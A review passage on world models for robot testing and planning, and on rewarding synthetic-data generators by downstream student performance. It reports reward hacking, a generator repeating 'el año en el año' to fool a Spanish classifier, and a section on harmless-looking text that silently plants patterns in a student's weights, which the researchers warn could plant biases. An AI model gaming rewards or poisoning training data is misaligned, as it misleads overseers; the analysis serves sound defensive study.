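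When used to test a policy, the world model replaces the robot and its surroundings. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next image, and the policy uses that image to choose its next action. This could save a lot of work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 trials on real robots took 100 hours of human labour. The generated trials have to fail where real ones would, or a bad policy will look as good as a better one.

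For planning, the world model predicts the results of several possible actions before the robot commits to one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, use the following loop:

1. The policy proposes several plans, such as "turn left, then go forward".
2. Software translates each plan into the input that the world model accepts, which may be a text prompt, a camera path or a list of movements.
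3. The world model generates what the robot would see under each plan.
4. A scoring program compares the predictions with the goal and picks the best plan.
5. The robot carries out the plan, or just its first part, and the loop starts again from the new camera image.

This is a *closed-loop* test, because each action changes what the robot sees next. In an *open-loop* test, the world model predicts from real footage and nobody acts on the predictions. A world model can do well in an open-loop test and still fail in a closed-loop one, where a wrong prediction can lead the robot into situations that are harder to predict.

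### Appeal and control in World-in-World

Zhang and colleagues tested the planning loop on four tasks in simulated environments. Their most detailed results are for *active recognition*, in which a robot has to identify an object that is partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle. The robot can move to get a better view. The world model generates views from places the robot could go, which helps the robot choose a route and identify the object. The policy was a general 72-billion-parameter model for images and text.

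The researchers gave each world model a visual score, the average of an aesthetic predictor and an image-quality predictor, both trained to match human preferences. Task success did not reliably rise with this score, but it did rise with *controllability*, which the researchers measured by comparing the predicted view after an action with the view the robot actually got. This measure reflects more than control, since a prediction also loses points if the camera moves correctly but the wallpaper is wrong.

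Most of the world models were general video generators that take text prompts, which are a clumsy way to specify a turn of 22.5 degrees. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained some of them further on recordings of actions and the resulting views, a step called *action-conditioned post-training*. The recordings came from buildings that were not in the test. The table shows the share of 551 recognition trials that succeeded. Without a world model, the policy succeeded in 50.27% of trials.

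| World model | Before action training | After, with front view | After, with panoramic view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Video Diffusion (SVD), 1.5 billion parameters | 57.71% | 57.89% | 60.98% |
| Cosmos-Predict2, 2 billion | 55.35% | 58.98% | 60.25% |
| Wan2.2, smaller version, 5 billion | 55.35% | 57.16% | 56.26% |
| Wan2.1, 14 billion | 58.26% | 62.25% | 62.61% |
| Wan2.2, larger version | 59.53% | – | 62.43% |
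| Runway Gen4, commercial | 64.79% | – | – |

Wan2.1 rose from 58.26% to 62.61% with action training and a panoramic view. The small SVD model reached 60.98%, beating the much larger version of Wan2.2, which scored 59.53% without action training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding action data helps a robot more than using a better pretrained generator.

SVD is a weak example of this, however. It beat the larger model by only 8 trials out of 551, and nearly all its improvement from action training came with the panoramic view. With the ordinary front view, its score rose by only 0.18 points. Wan2.1 is a better example because it gained four points with the front view alone.

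The main counterexample is Runway Gen4, a polished commercial generator that scored highest even though it had no action training and took only text prompts. It also needed the fewest steps, averaging 4.06 compared with 6.24 for the policy alone. Runway does not publish the model's size or training data, so it is unclear whether visual quality helped or the model simply predicts scenes better. Still, the result shows that a generator made for human viewers can also be useful to a robot.

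The world models helped much less when a robot arm had to grasp and place objects. The best one raised the 72-billion-parameter policy's success from 44.5% to 46.5%, a difference of four trials out of 200. A weaker policy improved from 24.0% to 44.7% with the same world model, so the benefit also depends on how good the policy's first proposals are. Running more simulations also helped: when the average number per recognition trial rose from 3 to 11, success with the action-trained SVD rose from 53.36% to 60.98%.

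### Different scores for the same generator

The generators in World-in-World differ in size, training data and type of control, and any of these differences could hide an effect of appeal. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using one generator throughout and changing only the score used to choose among its predictions. The generator, Cosmos Policy, produces each action together with a picture of its expected result. At every decision in 24 simulated kitchen tasks, it produced four candidates, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score.

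| How the robot chose | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| A single candidate, with no choice | 65.9% |
| Aesthetic quality | 65.7% |
| Image quality | 65.3% |
| Progress towards the goal, judged by an AI model | 64.7% |
| Cosmos Policy's own estimate of success | 66.8% |

Choosing the best-looking prediction made no measurable difference, and neither did choosing by scores designed to detect progress. To see how much a perfect score could have helped, Yuan and colleagues returned the simulator to 48 recorded decisions and tried 16 candidates at each. A random choice led to success 68.9% of the time and the best choice 79.2%. At 42 of the 48 decisions, either every candidate led to success or none did, so no score could have made a difference there.

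This limits what the experiment shows about appeal. The predicted pictures for one decision were also nearly identical, differing by 0.60% in average pixel error, so an aesthetic predictor had little to compare. The results are good evidence against using an appeal score to choose actions with this model, but weaker evidence about whether an engineer should prefer an attractive generator to an ugly one.

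### Fourteen world models in WorldArena

In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 14 world models on videos of two-armed robots. They evaluated each model's videos on 16 metrics, including sharpness, smoothness of motion, depth accuracy and agreement with instructions, and averaged the results into one score. Seventy annotators also judged 3,500 videos.

The combined score correlated more strongly with human judgement (0.825) than with the videos' value as training data (0.600) or with success at planning (0.360). This was true even though only three of the score's 16 parts measure visual quality, while others measure physics and control.

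The researchers tested how useful six of the models were for two tasks in a simulator. For the training test, each world model generated 25 trajectories per task. A policy called π0.5 trained on them and then made 100 attempts. For the planning test, the world model predicted a video of the whole task, an inverse dynamics model turned the video into commands, and the simulated robot followed them.

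| Source | Aesthetic quality | Image quality | Policy trained on its data: adjust bottle / click bell | Direct planning: adjust bottle / click bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | – | – | 77% / 66% | – |
| WoW | 0.387 | 0.459 | 45% / 71% | 20% / 21% |
| RoboMaster | 0.384 | 0.349 | 7% / 68% | 8% / 20% |
| Vidar | 0.407 | 0.415 | 13% / 53% | 2% / 19% |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.396 | 0.388 | 15% / 41% | 12% / 20% |
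| TesserAct | 0.459 | 0.332 | 1% / 35% | 1% / 35% |
| Genie Envisioner | 0.329 | 0.231 | 7% / 21% | 10% / 20% |

TesserAct had the highest aesthetic score of the six, but the policy trained on its data succeeded at the bottle task only 2% of the time, no better than with no training on the task. WoW scored lower on aesthetics but produced the best data. On the bell task, the policy succeeded 71% of the time with WoW's data and 66% with real data, although a five-point gap could easily be chance with 100 attempts each.

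The table's figures for the six models give a correlation of about 0.01 between aesthetic quality and the trained policy's average success. For image quality, which penalises blur, noise and bad exposure, the correlation is about 0.83. Both measures come from predictors trained on human ratings. A clear picture of the gripper may help an inverse dynamics model find the right command, while attractive lighting would not. But six models are too few to establish this, and leaving out TesserAct would raise the correlation for aesthetic quality to about 0.56.

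The same caution applies to the published correlations. If the planning correlation was calculated from six models, the data are compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.9. TesserAct's planning results are also identical to its training results, which may be a copying error.

The generators that people liked best, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, were not among the six. Both are closed commercial systems, and both scored about 0.12 for how closely the robot arm followed the path in the real video. Ctrl-World, a model trained on robot actions, scored 0.48. This comparison favours Ctrl-World because it receives the exact actions as input. A generator that gets only the instruction "click the bell" may show a good movement along a different path.

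As a test bed, Ctrl-World ranked five policies much as the simulator did. Cosmos-Predict 2.5 agreed less closely with the simulator, although its images were sharper. Both showed more successes than the simulator, probably because their training videos contained mostly successful attempts.

### Practising inside a world model

A policy can also improve by trial and error inside a world model. In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Shang and colleagues (2026) started with a policy already trained on demonstrations. The policy acted inside a world model, a separate reward network estimated how well each attempt was going, and reinforcement learning made successful actions more likely. They then tested the policy in the RoboTwin simulator, which computes the physics instead of generating video.

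| Where the policy practised | Click bell | Adjust bottle |
|---|---|---|
| No further practice | 43.75% | 55.08% |
| iVideoGPT | 52.53% | 56.25% |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 67.38% | 63.48% |
| Ctrl-World | 69.53% | 70.70% |
| WoVR | 75.00% | 67.19% |
| The simulator itself | 87.30% | 78.90% |

All these world models helped, so a world model doesn't have to be perfect to be useful for practice. A poor result can also come from the scoring as well as from the video. When a general AI model replaced the reward network in judging the attempts, the policy that practised in Cosmos-Predict 2.5 reached only 54.10% on the bell task.

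Jin and colleagues also tested six world models on a real two-armed robot, which had to pour water and wipe a table. Training data from three of the models led to no successes, and the best result with generated data was 40% on one task and 0% on the other. Success rates in the two simulators were correlated, but neither predicted success on the real robot well. For example, CogVideoX completed 2% of tasks as a planner in the LIBERO simulator and 50% of attempts at one of the real tasks. TesserAct led in LIBERO with 38% but managed only 30% and 0% on the real tasks. The model ranking in the earlier WorldArena table may therefore not hold outside its simulator either.

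### Generated roads for self-driving cars

In *WorldLens*, Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on world models for driving. Annotators rated the videos from 1 to 10 for realism, physical plausibility, consistency and safe behaviour. OpenDWM received the highest rating for realism, but it was only 2.76 out of 10.

The researchers then ran a detector trained on real footage on the generated videos. On a standard measure of 3D detection, it scored lowest on OpenDWM's videos (21.96%) and highest on DiST-4D's (33.22%), out of six models. The best score in the comparison's reference row was 44.72%. DiST-4D also uses real frames as input, which may make the positions of cars easier to reproduce. People's ratings were of some use here, since they also ranked DiST-4D highest for physical plausibility and safety.

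Like the reverse test in the image experiments, this does not show whether a detector trained on generated scenes would work on real roads.

Liang and colleagues also tested an existing driving program on generated streets. In the open-loop version, where the program's decisions did not affect the car, five world models scored between 71% and 79% on a measure of safety, progress and comfort. In the closed-loop version, where they did, the program completed only 7% to 14% of its route on average before it crashed, left the road or ran out of time.

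The two percentages measure different things, so the size of the drop means little by itself. The paper also gives no closed-loop result for the same program outside the generated worlds, so it is unclear how many crashes the program itself caused. The open-loop scores rank the five world models in the same order as the closed-loop test, except that the top two are reversed. An open-loop test may therefore be good enough for choosing between world models but greatly overstate how ready they are for use.

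### Judging a world model by decisions

These studies find that appeal predicts usefulness poorly, though there is some evidence that sharp images help. They can't show whether tuning a video generator on human choices makes it a worse world model, because none of them compares a world model before and after preference tuning.

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that researchers often claim more for a world model than their tests support. It arranges tests in levels from L0 to L7. The lowest levels test whether a video looks plausible (L0), matches held-out footage (L1), fits the instruction (L2) and obeys physics (L3). L4 tests whether changing the action changes the result in the right way. The top levels test whether the model predicts success correctly (L5), ranks policies correctly (L6) and leads to better decisions (L7).

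L4 is important because a world model can predict well without responding to actions. Suppose the gripper picks up the cup in 95% of the training videos. A model that always shows the cup rising will be right in about 95% of similar videos, even if it ignores the gripper. It has learned P(what happens next | the past), while a planner needs P(what happens next | the past, do(action)). The "do" means that the planner sets the action, which may be one that a skilled demonstrator would never choose.

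For the higher levels, Yu and colleagues define several measures. *Pairwise ranking accuracy* is the share of policy pairs that the world model ranks correctly. *Policy lift* is how much a policy improves in reality after training in the world model. The *exploitability gap* is a policy's success inside the model minus its success in reality.

Suppose three policies succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time on a real robot, and 60%, 80% and 75% of the time in the world model. The model overestimates all three but ranks two of the three pairs correctly. An engineer then trains the 50% policy inside the model until it succeeds there 90% of the time, and it reaches 55% on the robot. The policy lift is 5 points and the exploitability gap is 35 points. Half of the 10-point gain in the model came from the model's mistakes, much as a generator can raise its reward through mistakes in a reward model.

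Yu and colleagues also advise against averaging low and high levels into one score, because good visual quality could then make up for poor control. The combined score in WorldArena has this weakness. Ma and colleagues avoid it by having annotators give a simulated trial 2 or 3 points if it ended like the real one and 0 or 1 if it did not. A trial with the right outcome therefore always scored higher than one with the wrong outcome, however good the video looked. The annotated trials came from 324,000 short segments, with 20 to 30 chained together in each trial.

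From these trials and other experiments, Ma and colleagues conclude that the quality of a test bed depends mainly on how faithfully it follows the robot's actions over a long trial, and less on its realism over short periods. They still include aesthetic quality and image quality among the six measures in their summary tables, so they evidently think appearance has some relevance.

A policy that learns inside a world model also starts to try actions that were not in the demonstrations. *WoVR+* (2026) warns that a test on held-out demonstrations misses this change, and adds a test on actions from exploring policies. An engineer can run a small version of this test by recording a few dozen clumsy or failed attempts on the real robot, giving the same actions to each candidate world model, and counting how often the generated attempt also fails. The test needs successful attempts too, because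 a model that always predicts failure would otherwise get a perfect score.

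## Rewarding a data generator for what its student learns

Engineers can use tests on a downstream model to train a generator as well as to choose between finished ones. A *downstream reward* scores an output by how much it improves the downstream model. The hard part is estimating that improvement for thousands or millions of separate outputs.

### Two nested optimisations

Suppose a generator writes a dataset D, and let A(D) be the student that results from training on it. The goal is to find the generator that maximises

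average of Φ(A(D)) over the datasets D that it writes,

where Φ measures how well the student does on held-out real data. One optimisation, the student's training, sits inside another, the search for a generator.

The direct method is to write a dataset, train a student on it, measure Φ and use the result as the reward. Each reward requires a full training run and is a single number for the whole dataset. In one experiment in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026), the generator wrote 98,304 texts per round. A single score for that many texts can't show which ones helped and which did harm. The researchers estimate that the direct method could take thousands of times as much compute as ordinary reinforcement learning, which scores each text separately.

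### Influence scores

A method that takes less compute estimates how one small training step on a single example would change the student's loss on held-out data. Let g be the gradient of the student's loss on that example, and h the gradient of its loss on the held-out data. A step of size η changes the student's parameters by −ηg, so the held-out loss changes by about −η(g · h). The dot product g · h is the example's *influence*. If it is positive, training on the example should lower the held-out loss.

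Take a student with two weights, w₁ and w₂, that predicts w₁u + w₂v from the inputs (u, v). Both weights start at 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The held-out example has inputs (2, 1) and the correct answer 5. The student predicts 3, so the loss is 2 and its gradient is −2 · (2, 1) = (−4, −2). The generator offers two training items:

| Item | Inputs | Answer | Student's prediction | Gradient | Influence | Held-out loss after a step of 0.1 |
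|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | (−2, 0) | 8 | 1.28 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 | 3 | (2, 4) | −16 | 3.92 |

Item A helps and item B hurts, as the signs predict. But B's answer is correct, because the weights (3, −1) fit both items and the held-out example exactly. A student that trains only on A ends with weights of (3, 1) and predicts 7 for the held-out example, which returns its loss to 2. B then has an influence of 32, and A has none because the student has nothing left to learn from it. So an influence score applies to one student at one stage of its training.

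The dot product is symmetric, so the computation can be reduced further. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes training a copy of the student once on the held-out data, then scoring each text by how far the copy's loss on that text has fallen. In the example, one step on the held-out item lowers A's loss from 2 to 1.28 and raises B's to 3.92. These figures match the earlier ones exactly only because the student's three errors are equally large. A text that repeats a held-out example would score well on this measure, but the method also rewards quality and faithfulness to a source text, which should discourage such copying.

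### Montessori-Instruct

Li, Yu and Xiong (2024), in *Montessori-Instruct*, used influence to tune a teacher, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

1. The teacher writes 1,000 examples, which give the student some initial training.
2. It writes about 10,000 more. For each one, the student trains for a single step, and the change in its loss on a reference set is the example's influence.
3. The researchers pair instructions of positive and negative influence that came from the same prompt. The teacher trains on 6,792 such pairs with DPO.
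4. The tuned teacher writes 10,000 new examples, and a fresh student trains on them.

The next table shows the results for a student with 8 billion parameters. The win rate, corrected for answer length, is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred this student's answers to those of a student trained on the untuned teacher's data. MT-Bench tests conversation and is scored out of 10.

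| Source of the student's data | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned teacher | 50% | 6.49 |
| GPT-4o as teacher | 54.95% | 5.92 |
| Teacher tuned on GPT-4o's ratings of its examples | 53.42% | 6.73 |
| Teacher tuned on influence, one round | 54.92% | 6.90 |
| Teacher tuned on influence, two rounds | 56.82% | 7.09 |

The tuned teacher did about as well as GPT-4o on one test and much better on the other. But tuning on GPT-4o's ratings achieved more than half of the first round's gain on both tests, so influence accounts for only part of the gain. The reference set consisted of GPT-4's answers, and a model from the same family judged the results, so the student may have learned GPT-4's style as well as its skills. On maths problems, which have definite answers, accuracy stayed at 58.76% after one round and rose to 60.05% after two. The paper's abstract reports a relative improvement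 of 46.24% on MT-Bench, but the scores in its table rise by about 9%.

*Optimsyn* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses influence to train a model that writes instructions for the generator. For each source document, this model drafts several sets of instructions, the generator (a large language model) follows them to write questions and answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the instructions whose questions and answers have the highest influence. In a preliminary analysis, datasets whose gradients resembled those of the validation data trained better students, but datasets whose embeddings resembled those of the validation data often did not, so text that looks like the target data may still train a student poorly.

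A student trained on the resulting data answered 56.96% of a set of history questions correctly, compared with 52.76% for one trained on the best existing dataset. On health questions it scored 56.97%, below the 60.51% for the best existing dataset. The existing datasets also had different source texts and writers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

### Dataset Policy Gradient

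Influence looks one step ahead, while a real student trains for many steps on examples that interact, as A and B did. Thrush and colleagues account for this with Dataset Policy Gradient. In each round:

1. The generator writes a batch of texts, and each text gets a weight of 1 in the student's training loss.
2. The student trains on the batch for up to 96 steps.
3. Software works backwards through the whole training run to find how much Φ would rise if each text's weight rose slightly. This derivative is called a *metagradient*.
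4. Each text's metagradient becomes its reward, reinforcement learning updates the generator, and the student returns to its starting point.

So one training run gives a separate reward for every text. Thrush and colleagues prove that these rewards push the generator in nearly the same direction as the direct method would, if the student takes small steps on large batches. The proof assumes plain gradient descent and convex losses, but the losses of neural networks are not convex.

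Plain gradient descent failed on most of their tasks, while Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, succeeded. Adam rescales the step for each parameter, which can reverse an example's effect. In the two-weight student, an example with a gradient of (−1, 3) has an influence of −2, so it would do harm under plain gradient descent. Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so the example helps.

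The researchers chose strange targets to test how much control the method gives. They asked the generator, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, only to rephrase English Wikipedia articles. For one target, its rephrasings had to change the weights of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, so that the signs of the changes in one corner of a weight matrix formed a QR code. After 200 rounds and almost 20 million texts, the code scanned correctly. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost.

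A more practical target was predicting short story passages in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The generator learned to write in the right language, although its prompts didn't mention any language. The next table gives a Llama student's perplexity on test passages (lower is better). Each generated set contained 10 million tokens.

| Student's extra training data | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|
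| None | 204.3 | 133.9 |
| Untuned generator | 218.4 | 141.0 |
| Generator rewarded with one score per dataset | 228.6 | 132.0 |
| Generator rewarded for similar embeddings | 206.8 | 135.2 |
| Dataset Policy Gradient | 31.1 | 64.0 |
| The passages used to compute the reward | 17.9 | 43.8 |

Dataset Policy Gradient was far better than the other rewards. However, its reward came from the student's loss on 2,320 real passages, and training directly on those passages worked even better (last row), which limits the method's practical value.

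### Ask to Distill

*Ask to Distill* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids training the student on each candidate. Its method prepares questions for *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes an answer, a stronger teacher gives its own next-token probabilities at every point in that answer, and the student is trained towards those probabilities. The generator therefore writes only questions, and it starts as a copy of the student.

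A good question leads the student to places where the teacher can correct it. To find such questions, the frozen student answers each candidate once, and the method computes two quantities at every token:

- δ, the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities over the tokens that either considers most likely
- ω, the total probability that the teacher gives to the student's own most likely tokens.

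The token's score is min(δ/δ_ref, 1) · ω, where δ measures how strongly the teacher and student disagree, δ_ref is a fixed scale, and ω is the share of the teacher's probability on tokens that the student also considers likely. If the two models disagree strongly, the score is 0.9 when that share is 90% and 0.1 when it is 10%. The second score is low because this form of distillation adjusts only the student's likely tokens, so it could hardly teach the student the teacher's choice.

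The question's reward is the sum of these scores divided by L^α, where L is the length of the answer and α lies between 0 and 1. Two further factors reduce the reward for long answers and for questions that resemble others in the batch.

Sun and colleagues compared sources of questions across six student-teacher pairs. For each pair, the table shows average accuracy on six tests, from three training runs. "High-disagreement" questions are the 20% of real questions on which student and teacher differed most.

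| Student (and teacher) | Before | Untuned writer's questions | Real questions | High-disagreement real questions | Ask to Distill | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: Qwen3-1.7B | 25.7 | 41.1 | 43.0 | 44.1 | 46.2 | 48.4 |
| Maths: R1-Distill-1.5B | 38.8 | 48.2 | 50.5 | 48.6 | 51.6 | 51.7 |
| Maths: R1-Distill-7B | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 62.3 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| Code: Qwen3-4B (4B teacher) | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 39.6 | 41.8 |
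| Code: Qwen3-4B (30B teacher) | 28.7 | 29.5 | 30.2 | 32.2 | 35.7 | 50.0 |
| Code: Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 19.7 | 19.8 | 20.2 | 20.5 | 21.2 | 32.0 |

Ask to Distill came first in every row of the table, ahead of even real questions. It led the next-best source by 0.7 to 4.6 points. On tasks where the student had to use tools and talk to a simulated customer, its lead was only 1 point. Repeating the procedure with the improved student for two more rounds added 0.44 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from the first round.

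The researchers also tested whether the score predicts learning. They gave the student one update on each of 1,500 real questions and measured how much closer it came to the teacher on other questions. This improvement had a rank correlation of 0.750 with the score, or 0.399 after controlling for answer length, the student's success rate and its uncertainty. When they trained students on five sets of questions sorted by score, accuracy rose from 41.1% with the lowest-scoring set to 43.5% with the fourth, then fell to 43.1% with the highest. These tests used real questions, so they don't show how reliable the score remains once a generator has learned to maximise it.

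An even simpler signal is whether the student fails. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train a question writer to prefer questions that a target model got wrong. Nonsense questions also cause failures, so another language model first removed invalid ones. The failure signal also can't distinguish a question that is slightly too hard from one the student can't learn from, whereas ω is meant to.

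### Steering an image generator with a classifier

A classifier can steer an image generator without changing the generator's weights. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) first train a classifier on ordinary generated images. Whenever the classifier's accuracy on real validation photographs stops rising, they generate more images using Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a modified sampler. At each denoising step, the sampler estimates the finished image, passes it to the classifier and shifts the image in the direction that raises the entropy of the classifier's prediction.

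The entropy is 0.06 if the classifier gives one of two categories a probability of 99%, and 0.69 if it gives each 50%. The method therefore produces images that are hard for the current classifier to classify. In the "school bus" category, the early additions had unusual colours, and later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints. The earlier classifier tests had shown that this kind of variety was missing.

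With the training setup held constant on 100 ImageNet categories, the method matched the best result of ordinary generation using 400,000 images instead of 3 million. On all 1,000 categories, it did better with 640,000 images than ordinary generation did with 13 million. Compared with earlier published results from prompts with category names, the method mainly reduced the number of images needed. Accuracy on the 100 categories was 74.3% with 1.9 million images, against 73.3% with 6.5 million in *Fake it till you make it*. On the full set, it was 55.1% with 9.1 million images, against an earlier 54% with 64 million. Training on real photographs gave 88.5% on the 100 categories and 82.6% on the full set, so most of the gap between synthetic and real images remained.

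A classifier's entropy is a rough guide to an image's usefulness, because it is also high for a badly drawn bus. Accuracy rose with moderate steering and fell when the steering was too strong.

### Overfitting to one student or one test

A generator tuned for one student may write data that suits no other, but the evidence so far suggests that the benefits can transfer. The teacher that *Montessori-Instruct* tuned for a student of 1.1 billion parameters also wrote better data for four larger students from different model families. Texts from Dataset Policy Gradient, tuned for the chat version of a Llama model, lowered the base version's Spanish perplexity from 163.0 to 20.2. This second result is weaker evidence because the two versions are closely related.

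Overfitting to the held-out data is harder to rule out. Fan and colleagues used the test questions of MedQA, a medical exam, to compute their reward and then reported accuracy on MedQA, so that score isn't independent evidence. *Montessori-Instruct* shows how much using evaluation data can matter. The win rate rose from 54.92% to 57.64% when the teacher's example prompts came from the evaluation itself.

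An engineer needs one set of real data for the reward, another for deciding when to stop and a third for the final test. A score that rises on the first set but not on the second is the usual sign of overfitting. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues similarly used validation photographs only to decide when to add new images and to choose settings. They then tested on more than a million other photographs, where accuracy was slightly higher than on the validation photographs.

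### Exploited scores and renewed narrowing

Scores that stand in for real learning are also open to reward hacking. Thrush and colleagues also rewarded the generator with a classifier that recognises Spanish. The generator learned to repeat "el año en el año" ("the year in the year"), which the classifier accepted, and the student's perplexity rose from 204 to 368. In *Ask to Distill*, longer answers have more tokens that can add to the score, and removing the length penalty lowered accuracy on a 30-problem maths competition by 6.6 points. A reward that keeps rising while newly trained students stop improving is a clear warning of reward hacking.

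Narrowing can return here too, because an influence score, like a reward model's score, applies to one output at a time. But unlike human appeal, an output's influence falls as the student learns, as item A's did. Rescoring with an updated student therefore works against narrowing. If the student is frozen, the score doesn't discourage repetition, so *Ask to Distill* needs a separate penalty for similar questions. Without it, accuracy on the same maths competition fell by 6.0 points.

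The held-out data also determines what the generator produces less of. After tuning, the teacher in *Montessori-Instruct* wrote fewer requests for translation and calculation and more for open-ended writing. That mix may suit a student tested on conversation, but a student that has to translate would train on fewer translation examples. Comparing the mix of tasks before and after tuning would reveal the shift.

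### Changes that a reader cannot see

Thrush and colleagues repeated the QR-code experiment with a small image of the number 67. The texts still read like ordinary, slightly clumsy Wikipedia rephrasings, so nobody checking them would find the image, but training on them made the image appear in the student's weights. When the goal was instead to shrink the student's weights, the texts became obvious gibberish.

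Reading the data is therefore not enough to show that it is safe to train on. The researchers warn that someone could use the method to plant a bias or an unwanted behaviour through harmless-looking text. An engineer can train a second student on the untuned generator's data and compare the two students on tasks unrelated to the reward. This would catch broad side effects but could miss a change that appears only on a rare input.

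### When the extra training is worth its cost

If there is enough real data to compute a downstream reward, the simplest alternative is to train the student directly on that data. This worked best in the Spanish and German experiments. A downstream reward makes more sense when there are too few real examples to train on without the student memorising them, or when the engineer is allowed to use them for testing but not training.

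Filtering is often enough if the generator already writes some useful examples. In *Synthetic Data RL*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as the generator without tuning it. They asked it for harder versions of problems the student solved and easier versions of those it failed, then kept 500 problems that the student solved only occasionally. Reinforcement learning on these raised the student, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 62.5% to 91.7% on grade-school maths, nearly matching the result of training on the full set of human-written problems.

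How often a generator already produces something useful is a good guide to whether to filter its output or train it. If three texts in ten have positive influence, an engineer who filters has to generate little more than three for each one kept. An English rephrasing model almost never writes Spanish, so no practical filter could have found the Spanish texts that helped the student. Steering falls between filtering and training. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues found that it made each image take 1.82 times as long to generate, but still used about a fifth of the computation needed to generate a large surplus and keep the hardest images.

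Tuning also adds less computing time per example as the dataset grows. *Montessori-Instruct* took 5.84 seconds per training example for the larger student, compared with 0.49 without tuning. In the same computing time, the untuned teacher could have written about twelve times as much data and the student could have trained on it, but the paper doesn't make that comparison. Spread over 100,000 examples instead of 10,000, the extra time would fall to about half a second each, though the benefit may not last at that scale. Sun and colleagues report that their questions use training tokens efficiently, but not that the whole process takes less computation overall.

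Before deciding whether to tune a generator, an engineer can try better prompts or a two-model method such as BARE, then score a few hundred outputs from the existing generator. If a fair number score well, filtering is cheaper than tuning. If almost none do and the project needs a large dataset, tuning is worth a pilot that compares the tuned generator's data with filtered data from the untuned generator, produced at the same cost.

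## Training components for the models that read their output

When a system feeds one model's output directly to another at run time, developers can reward the generator based on how well the whole system performs its task. They don't need to estimate what a student model would learn from the output, as they would with influence scores.

Suppose a shop uses two models to handle refunds. A *writer* turns each customer's phone call into a note, and a *reader* acts on the note. The writer can produce a flowing paragraph or a list of labelled fields. The shop can also choose between a reader that converses well and one built to process fields. People who judge each model alone prefer the paragraph and the conversational reader. The share of correct refunds, with invented figures, is as follows:

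| | Conversational reader | Field reader |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 70% | 50% |
| List of fields | 60% | 90% |

The two favourites together get 70% right, while the two less popular versions get 90%. Starting from the favourites, changing only the note lowers the result to 60%, and changing only the reader lowers it to 50%. An engineer who tests one replacement at a time would keep the favourites, even though the other pair is better. Trying all four combinations is easy here, but two real networks have far too many possible settings. Training both networks on the final result is an alternative, though it can also get stuck at a pair like the favourites.

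### A language model that writes prompts for an image generator

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example of poor coordination in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-Level DPO*. They asked GPT-4 for three images of a cat getting progressively angrier. GPT-4 wrote three prompts, and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E drew one picture from each. On one attempt, the prompts described a calm, a slightly irritated and a very angry cat. DALL-E followed all three, but the pictures showed no clear progression. Another attempt, with a slightly annoyed, an angry and a furious cat, worked. In both attempts, GPT-4 also changed the cat's fur and surroundings between prompts, which probably made the progression harder to see.

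The paper lists three obstacles to tuning such a system as a whole:

- Gradients can't pass through text, so the usual way of training connected networks together doesn't work.
- Preferences about the final result don't split into preferences about each component. A viewer can say which set of cats is better, but not which model deserves the credit.
- Most benchmarks test whole systems, so there may be no suitable data for a subtask such as writing prompts for a sequence.

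Their method, SysDPO, starts from the probability of everything the system produces. Let x be the request, y the language model's text, which contains the prompts y₁, y₂ and y₃, and z₁, z₂ and z₃ the pictures. Each picture depends only on its own prompt, so

p(y, z | x) = p_text(y|x) · p_image(z₁|y₁) · p_image(z₂|y₂) · p_image(z₃|y₃).

DPO uses the logarithm of this probability relative to the reference models, which turns the product into a sum:

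G(y, z) = log[p_text(y|x)/p_text,ref(y|x)] + Σᵢ log[p_image(zᵢ|yᵢ)/p_image,ref(zᵢ|yᵢ)].

The usual DPO loss then compares G for the better and worse sets of pictures, each with its own prompts. Each model's weights appear only in its own terms, so training doesn't need to backpropagate from the pictures through the text. SysDPO uses denoising errors for the image terms, as Diffusion-DPO does.

However, the same preference judgment trains both models, so if the prompts were good but the image generator drew the second cat badly, training also pushes the language model away from its good prompts. Over many pairs, good prompts should appear in preferred examples more often than in rejected ones, provided the data contains enough different combinations. The paper's proof that the method reaches the right optimum therefore assumes that every combination can occur in the training data.

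Wang and colleagues tested SysDPO with the language model Llama-3-8B and Stable Diffusion 1.5. The requests were for three pictures in which some attribute, such as brightness or coldness, increases. The preferences came from a network that scores each attribute from 0 to 1, not from people. If the pictures score a₁, a₂ and a₃, the set scores

q = a₃ − a₁ − |a₂ − (a₁ + a₃)/2|.

This favours a large increase in score from the first picture to the last, with the middle picture's score halfway between them. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give q = 0.8, while 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give q = 0.5.

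| System | Sets in the right order | Average q |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32% | −0.20 |
| Best of four sets, without training | 67% | 0.16 |
| Only the image generator trained | 38% | −0.03 |
| Only the language model trained | 65% | 0.23 |
| Both trained | 73% | 0.25 |

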